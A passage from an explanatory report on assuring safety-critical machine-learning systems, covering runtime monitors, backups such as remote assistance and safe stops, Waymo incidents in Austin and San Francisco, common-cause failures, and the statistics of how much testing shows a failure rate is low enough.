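Tsai and Hariri also measured how often the new monitor rejected acceptable commands when there was no fault. The rate rose from 1% with a look-ahead of one step to 11% with six, then fell to 2% with eight. The mission success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, so the number of runs was probably small and the pattern may be due to chance.

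### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

For some systems, such as a sepsis model, no formula like the one for braking distance gives the point at which a score becomes dangerous. Engineers can instead build a monitor that checks whether an input looks unlike the training data, on the theory that the model is more likely to be wrong on such inputs. They score the monitor on its misses, where it accepts an input that the model gets wrong, and its false alarms, where it rejects an input that the model gets right. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

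Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They used a strict standard, counting the network as wrong if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or marked something else as a runway. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

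One study of an aircraft vision system combined three monitors. The first checked the operating limits by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with those of a normal approach. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values as unfamiliar. The third rejected results when the network's internal values fell outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

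| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. They caught errors on 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if they had rejected the same number at random. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The monitor of internal values had the highest share of errors among the images it rejected, at about 38%, compared with 21% for the unfamiliar-image monitor.

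The unfamiliar-image monitor was better at detecting damaged images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor caught all of these errors, but it did so by rejecting every image, including those the network got right. It did much worse with medium "frosted" blur, where it caught errors on 6.0% of images and missed errors on 32.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. They deliberately chose a simple method for detecting unfamiliar images, and they judged each image separately, whereas a real aircraft could compare several in a row.

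More sophisticated monitors may do better, but they would still be weaker than a physical rule. Speed and distance determine whether the car can stop before reaching the lorry. Unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error, because a network can handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Designers have to set the alarm threshold using sample data, and the error rates they measure may not hold if real inputs differ. An alarm may also come too late for the backup to act.

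### Letting the monitor use a learned output

A physical rule still needs measurements, and if the distance to the lorry comes from the learned detector that missed the lorry, the monitor will miss it too. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, avoids this by giving the monitor its own obstacle detector, which applies a geometric algorithm to lidar (laser distance) data. The Perception Simplex paper shows that detection is guaranteed if an obstacle at distance *x* is at least *kx + b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This condition also gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor has no information about where the lanes are, so it can make the car stop for an obstacle in the next lane.

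*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use the learned component's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. The monitor can also alert the planner to an obstacle the planner missed, and brake only if the new plan is unsafe too.

Tests of the lane-based monitor used the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each situation. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver alone crashed every time, while both the older monitor and the new one always stopped the car. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished only one run in ten with the older monitor and seven in ten with the new one. Those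 runs took about 15 seconds, against 10.5 without a monitor. In a separate simulator, a planner that received warnings from the monitor finished 29 of 39 runs. No single system used both links.

Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards prohibit unverifiable learned outputs in the safety layer. They argue for an exception when the output is independent of the function the monitor protects, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They prove that, under that condition, a missed obstacle alone still cannot cause a failure. They don't allow the monitor to use outputs that feed into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

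The proof covers only cases where lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, and point out that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can measure braking force directly, whereas the lane detector is a learned component. Their formulas also show that the new design is riskier than the older one when both detectors fail. As an invented example, suppose that a lane fault alone causes a failure 50% of the time, that a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and that a lane fault misleads the new monitor 80% of the time. When both faults occur, the chance of failure is 50% with the older monitor, 86% with the new one and 95% with none. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and note that neither design promises safety in this case,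 but the increase can be large.

The definition of independence also allows both outputs to come from the same network and sensors, as they did in the experiment. Heavy rain could degrade both at once, and the tests used only clear daylight and working sensors. At roadworks, cones can direct traffic across the painted lines. A lane detector that followed the paint could then assign a barrier to the next lane when the car was heading straight for it, and the monitor would ease off the accelerator instead of braking. The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not cover a worker who stepped out from behind the cones.

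## Providing backups and keeping them ready

A braking rule can stop a car in front of a parked lorry, but the car is then stopped in traffic, perhaps with passengers inside, and still has to continue or get off the road. Designers can choose from five backups for when the main system fails or cannot handle a situation: a safe stop, help from a remote person, handover to a person on the spot, a switch to an independent instrument, or a return to a manual procedure. These take very different amounts of time, and each can cause harm.

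### Stopping safely

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a stable state, usually a stop, that engineers call the *minimal risk condition*. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at that moment, which may still be high. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds, but finding a gap and pulling off the road takes longer and needs more of the software to work.

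A vehicle that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A driver at 100 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop, so they could not stop in time for a car standing 100 metres past a blind bend. Stopping on a hard shoulder also carries some risk. Truck drivers in the US have to put out warning devices when they stop there, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. Federal regulators have granted an exemption that lets such trucks use beacons on the cab, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

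Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. By contrast, a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica stopped in the travel lane, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Blocking the lane was probably the better choice there, but software can make that choice reliably only if it correctly identifies what the car has hit.

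Stopping is less useful for other systems. An insulin pump can stop only briefly because its users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so a dangerous build-up of acids can begin within hours. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all, so its backup has to keep it flying.

### Asking a remote person

In *remote assistance*, people at a distance respond to a vehicle's requests for help or suggest a path, but don't drive it. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company wrote that agents respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they spend looking. The driving software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Agents work at two sites in the US and two in the Philippines, and if one site goes down, the others take over its work. If a car loses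 contact altogether, it should find a place to pull over.

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph. At that speed, the car takes about 22 seconds to cover 20 metres. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Transmission delay accounts for little of the waiting time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures, and that no research or federal standard establishes what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. A quarter of a second matters little when the car is stopped and the agent needs ten seconds to read the scene. How often agents have to help would be more informative, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests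 isn't material because its software resolves most of them without help.

A wrong answer from a remote backup can be worse than a slow one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an example. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, but there was no crash.

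The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US licence might explain the mistake, but neither explanation has been established. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's US sites have shorter delays than its sites abroad. Talk 1370 reports that the NTSB has since added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation.

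The case also exposes a weakness in the assurance that cars will reject bad advice. If an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, the software has good grounds to reject the path. But when the software sends an agent a question because it can't identify an object, it has much less to check the answer against. One remedy would be to require a second agent to confirm a "No", since a wrong "No" sends a car past children, while a wrong "Yes" delays the car by a few seconds. That would double the work for those questions, and both agents could make the same mistake because they would see the same pictures.

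In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a remote assistant who supplies a fact such as the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. Waymo replies that the software stays in charge throughout. Koopman also argues that the car and the assistant together must be acceptably safe. This point matters more for assurance than whether the assistant counts as driving, because testing the software alone would miss the Austin error.

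### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

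Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

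*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), gives a different figure, over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This seems to count stops rather than cars, since fewer than 850 cars were there. But the report's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The emergency services' own backup, a telephone hotline, also jammed. City staff called it 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

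If 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, all 70 agents are free, and each request takes an agent one minute, 230 cars will wait at least a minute for an agent.

| Cars | Wait before an agent starts | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 70 | 0 minutes | 1 minute |
| Next 70 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Next 70 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Next 70 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Last 20 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |

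The average wait is 1 minute 40 seconds, but 230 of the 300 cars stand still for two minutes or more. If half the agents are busy with other cities, the last cars wait eight minutes. A steady overload is worse. If 90 requests arrive each minute and the agents can handle 70, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it reaches 600, and a new request waits more than eight minutes.

Ordinary days give little warning of this. If cars requested help independently and kept 35 agents busy on average, the number busy would typically vary by about six, and 70 agents would almost always be enough. A power cut makes the cars request help at the same time. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles, including when requests arrive in batches, so the problem was known well before 2025. Missy Cummings, a former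 adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025) that a power cut was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman called what happened an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, which could shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. Its product director said that Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to send these questions (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes much of the queue, but also a check that Waymo had added out of caution. Police direct traffic by hand when signals fail, and *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan)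 reports that Waymo's recall of November 2026 covered junctions under manual control. A car that crosses dark junctions more decisively has to be good at detecting officers who are directing traffic. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey's office that it can put fewer cars in service when its agents are busy. That limits the queue but reduces the number of rides, and Zoox would have to do it before the surge.

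### Handing over to a person on the spot

A person on board can act without a data link, but needs time to work out what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 53 metres in the shorter time and over 700 in the longer. Drivers can respond faster if they have to, but they still need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that this took about 35 to 40 seconds.

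United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins its own emergency stop, unless the danger is more immediate. Given the simulator results, 10 seconds is enough for many drivers but not all, so the car still needs the emergency stop.

People also stop paying attention when they have little to do. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle with a safety driver hit a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road. In its accident report, the NTSB found that the driver had been looking at her phone. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, long enough for an attentive person to brake.

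Trained professionals can fail too if the handover is sudden and confusing. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and its conventional autopilot disconnected. The readings recovered in less than a minute, but by then the pilots had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was close to a stall. It then stalled, and the pilots did not recover control before it hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the handover. French investigators noted that the crew had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

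### Independent instruments and manual procedures

A second instrument can take over in seconds if the crew or the software detects that the first one is wrong. An aircraft that loses satellite positioning can use ground radio beacons or an inertial system, which calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation. The inertial system's error can grow by about a nautical mile an hour, which is acceptable over an ocean but far too much for a landing in fog.

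On the Royal Majesty, the cruise ship that ran aground, the cable to the satellite antenna came loose soon after departure, and the receiver began to estimate the ship's position from heading and speed. The officers could have compared that position with the one from an independent receiver on the bridge, which used ground stations, but they did not do so effectively. A backup instrument gives no protection if nobody checks it, so someone has to specify who compares the two positions, how often, and how large a difference requires action.

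The independent instrument for an insulin pump is a finger-prick meter. A reading takes about a minute, and the wearer has to be awake. Sugar on the skin produces a falsely high reading. The meter and the sensor under the skin can also disagree when both are working, because the sensor's readings lag blood sugar by several minutes.

Manual procedures take longest to start. If a hospital loses its electronic records, the sepsis model loses its inputs and sends no alerts. Nurses can work out an early-warning score by hand from measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature, and phone a doctor if it is high. On a ward of 30 patients, at two minutes each, one round takes one person an hour. The procedure becomes dangerous when staff rush the arithmetic, don't know which patients have allergies, or assume that no alert means no problem.

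### The value of a backup

Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the backup fails once in 100 times when needed. If the two fail independently, both fail once in 100,000 uses. Now suppose that 10% of the main system's failures also disable the backup. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The chance that both fail is then

0.001 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

or 1.09 in 10,000, about eleven times worse than under independence.

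| Backup's own failure rate | Main failures that disable the backup | Both fail, per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | none | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2.0 |

Making the backup ten times more reliable barely helps, while cutting shared failures from 10% to 1% makes a joint failure about five times rarer. A backup with 10% shared failures is still worth having, because without it the system would fail 100 times per 100,000 uses.

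Two systems can fail together even when they come from separate teams or run on separate devices. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence task, working separately from the same specification. The versions then ran on a million random test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed, but at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two cases eight failed at once. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently, because programmers working apart had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

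The experiment used student programmers and a single problem, so its numbers don't transfer to a car or a pump. It also tested programs that do the same job, while a backup with a simpler job, such as braking, avoids some of the difficult inputs. But the finding is a good reason to doubt that one neural network can reliably back up another that learned from the same images, since the gaps in those images affect both.

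A single physical cause can disrupt several systems that a navigator thinks of as separate. In 2008 the lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland jammed satellite positioning around one of their own ships. *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009) reports that this affected the ship's positioning receivers, identification transponder, gyrocompass calibration and digital distress calling. Some receivers gave false positions instead of failing outright.

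A faulty glucose sensor works in the same way. If it falsely reads 250 mg/dL, the controller gives too much insulin and the low-glucose alarm stays silent, because both use that reading. A wearer who takes over and calculates a dose from the same reading makes the same error.

In San Francisco, the power outage darkened the traffic signals, led to many requests from cars to their agents, and slowed the traffic that cars had to cross to return. It also hit Waymo's own facilities, which is why the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. Some experts suspected that mobile service had failed too and cut cars off from their agents, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. An earthquake could cause all of these problems at once.

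### How backups decay

A backup can stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it. Suppose a standby instrument breaks once every 1,000 days on average, and the fault stays hidden until the next test. With a test every 30 days, the instrument is out of order about 1.5% of the time. With one test a year, it is out of order about 16% of the time, much higher than the 1-in-100 failure rate in the example above.

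Human skill can fade as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during the examination. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

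If the software caused the fall, doctors had come to rely on it within weeks. But the study was observational, so other changes could explain the result. The centres performed another 734 colonoscopies with the software in the later period, so their total workload rose by about three quarters. Even with the software, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before it was introduced. Something besides lost skill, such as busier doctors or a different mix of patients, may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the software. The result is a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without the software, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lost.

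Some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A drill that only checks whether a pilot can hold a heading would not detect these problems.

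Hospitals have to maintain paper forms, spare printers, phone lists and people who know how to use them. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, second in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026*. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, advised hospitals to plan for four weeks or more without critical technology after a cyberattack. A plan for a two-hour software upgrade is inadequate for an outage that long, because after a month the forms run out and new staff may never have written a drug chart by hand.

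A downtime plan can also fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. If a hospital keeps the plan only on its network, staff can't open it when the network is down. A reserve computer that runs the same security software as the others will fail with them if that software gets a bad update, as happened to computers around the world in July 2024. Hospitals can find such problems before a real outage by running drills, especially unannounced ones on a night shift, but they need a way to call a drill off if a patient is at risk.

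### What a backup test should record

A tick beside "backup tested" tells the next engineer almost nothing. A useful record covers:

- **The failure.** What the testers disabled, whether anyone knew in advance, and whether the system gave a false value or no value at all. A sensor stuck at 250 mg/dL is a different test from a disconnected one.
- **The times.** How long it took to notice the failure, to hand over and to reach a stable state, with the slowest case as well as the average.
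- **The load.** How many cars, patients or aircraft needed the backup at once, and how many people were on duty. A test with one car says nothing about a queue of 300.
- **The shared parts.** Which power supply, network, sensor, map, software and staff the backup used, and whether the test disabled those too.
- **The quality of the response.** Whether the remote agent gave the right answer, or where exactly the car stopped.
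- **The failures.** Every attempt that failed or needed help, including those that the testers stopped early.
- **The people and versions.** Who took part, when they last practised, and which software and procedure they used, so that a later change triggers a new test.
- **The return to normal.** Whether the main system received what happened while it was out. If a wearer injects 3 units by hand and the pump's controller resumes without that information, it may give the same insulin again.

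## Working out how much testing is enough

A backup that has worked in all 30 of its drills may still fail nearly one time in ten. A record with no failures limits how high a system's failure rate can be, but the limit is loose after only a few tests, and nobody can run enough tests to make it tight for the rarest failures.

### What a run without failures proves

If a system fails at random, at an average rate of *r* per use, the chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is *e*^(−*rn*). A system that fails once in 100 uses on average therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 100 uses without failing, so such a result is poor evidence that a system fails less often than that.

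Working backwards gives the amount of testing required:

1. The tester decides how unlikely a clean run must be before they reject a failure rate as too high. For 95% confidence, the usual choice, the limit is 5%.
2. A clean run has a 5% chance when *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which means that *rn* is about 3.
3. To rule out a rate of *r* or more, the tester therefore needs 3/*r* uses without a failure.
4. In the same way, *n* clean uses rule out any rate above 3/*n*.

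The 95% describes the test, which a system that fails at exactly the rate *r* would still pass one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

If a diagnostic model misses none of 100 diseased cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year might miss 30 of them. To lower that limit to 0.3%, the developers need to test the model on 1,000 diseased cases without a miss. Healthy patients don't count towards this total, so if 2% of patients have the disease, the developers would have to test 50,000 people to find 1,000 cases. One miss in the first 100 cases would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

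The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. A hundred textbook cases from one hospital would supply the required number of tests, but they wouldn't resemble real use.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show that their cars were safe enough before release by test-driving alone.

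Fleets have grown since then. At the four million miles a week Waymo reported in February 2026, driving 275 million miles takes about 69 weeks. But Waymo drives those miles with paying passengers and among other road users, so the evidence comes after the release it was meant to justify.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it allows for no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at Waymo's pace. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, including a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula.

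The choice of human death rate matters somewhat more. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles. The blog Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, that correction would raise the requirement by about 9%.

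### When the software changes

The 69-week estimate also holds only if the software stays the same throughout. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so a version in service for eleven weeks would drive about 22 million miles. If nobody died in that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3 / 22 million, or about 13.6 per 100 million miles, which is over 12 times the human rate. At four million miles a week, the limit would be 6.8, which is still far too high to be reassuring.

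Starting again from zero after every update is harsh, because most of the software usually stays the same. An assessor who is 95% sure that the old version met the target, and 90% sure that the update made nothing worse, can be at least 85% sure about the new one. But the doubts add up, so after five such updates with no new evidence, that minimum falls to 45%. A company could avoid the problem by freezing its software for 69 weeks, but that would leave known faults unfixed, such as the one around school buses.

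### Failure rates too low to test

Targets for aircraft software are much stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or about once in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. By comparison, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 25 mph is one death in about 3.7 million hours, so a large fleet of vehicles can gather useful evidence about deaths, but an aircraft manufacturer cannot gather such evidence about failures of its software.

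Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could take a shortcut by extrapolating from the bugs that programmers have already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the remaining bugs would show up so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

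Faster tests help only when the system handles few inputs in real use. For software that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Even for a sepsis model that scores each patient once a day, somebody has to know the right answer for every test case, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers can take longer than running the program. Simulation can produce test cases quickly, but they are useful only if the system fails in simulation the same way it fails on the road. Combining several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem either, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and those written by Knight and Leveson's students did not.

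Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by examining what a test without failures predicts. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give about even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. To be confident about a billion hours after a test of ordinary length, they would have to be nearly certain of the system's reliability before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process, experience with similar products or mathematical proof could justify that certainty, and found that each falls well short.

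According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Such software may well meet a target of one failure in ten billion hours, but nobody can establish that by testing it beforehand.

### Counting less serious events

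A fleet can count injuries as well as deaths. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. A fleet would need only about four million miles without an injury to rule out a rate that high. A large fleet will have injuries, so in practice analysts compare counts. If Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week at its recent rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have about 29 such crashes in eleven weeks. A version that doubled the rate would have about 59, and analysts would probably notice well before the eleven weeks ended.

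This approach assumes that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths. The ratio of deaths to injuries comes from human drivers, and software may crash differently. If a fleet caused 82% fewer injuries than human drivers but each one was ten times as likely to be fatal, it would cause 80% more deaths. Robotaxis could well cause fewer deaths per injury, because there is no drunk driving and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. But a car that fails to recognise closed freeway lanes might crash rarely and at high speed.

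### Adding what is already known

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything engineers learned before road testing, such as results from test tracks. A full Bayesian analysis would include this knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less detail. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

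An assessor might say only, "I am 90% sure that this car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate." The method then fills in the rest as unfavourably as that statement allows. After a clean run, the worst case is that the 90% sits at exactly a tenth of the human rate, and that the other 10% sits just above the human rate, where a clean run is the least surprising for an unsafe car. If *h* is the human death rate and *p* the assessor's starting confidence, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people after *n* clean miles is

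*p e*^(−0.1*hn*) / [*p e*^(−0.1*hn*) + (1 − *p*) *e*^(−*hn*)].

| Starting confidence | Miles without a death to reach 95% | Weeks at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million | 131 |
| 50% | 300 million | 75 |
| 90% | 76 million | 19 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs just over a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while one who starts at 50% needs slightly more than the full amount. The saving therefore depends on having good reasons for the 90%. If the company based that figure on its own opinion of its engineering, most of the final confidence would rest on that opinion. The method also works poorly if a death occurs during testing. The worst case would then assign the 90% to a fatality rate of zero, which the death has ruled out, and the confidence would fall to nothing unless the assessor had also committed to a lowest plausible rate.

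### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running record of its driverless cars' crashes on its Safety Impact page. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

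| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts here are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on those counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for mistakes in the benchmark. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. The table supports that for serious crashes (about 19 times fewer) but not for injury crashes (5.6 times fewer). The reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. It is 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear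 crashes, which include other drivers running into the back of a Waymo.

Waymo's staff did the analysis, which is a reason for caution. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But repeating it doesn't test the choices Waymo made. Changing either of two choices still leaves a large reduction in injury crashes. First, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Second, San Francisco accounts for over half of the expected injury crashes but only 30% of the miles, because its benchmark is so high. If that benchmark were twice what it should be, the overall reduction would be about 76%.

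The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the federal crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

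IIHS still had to rely on mileage that Waymo volunteered. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage but can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

### Objections to the comparison

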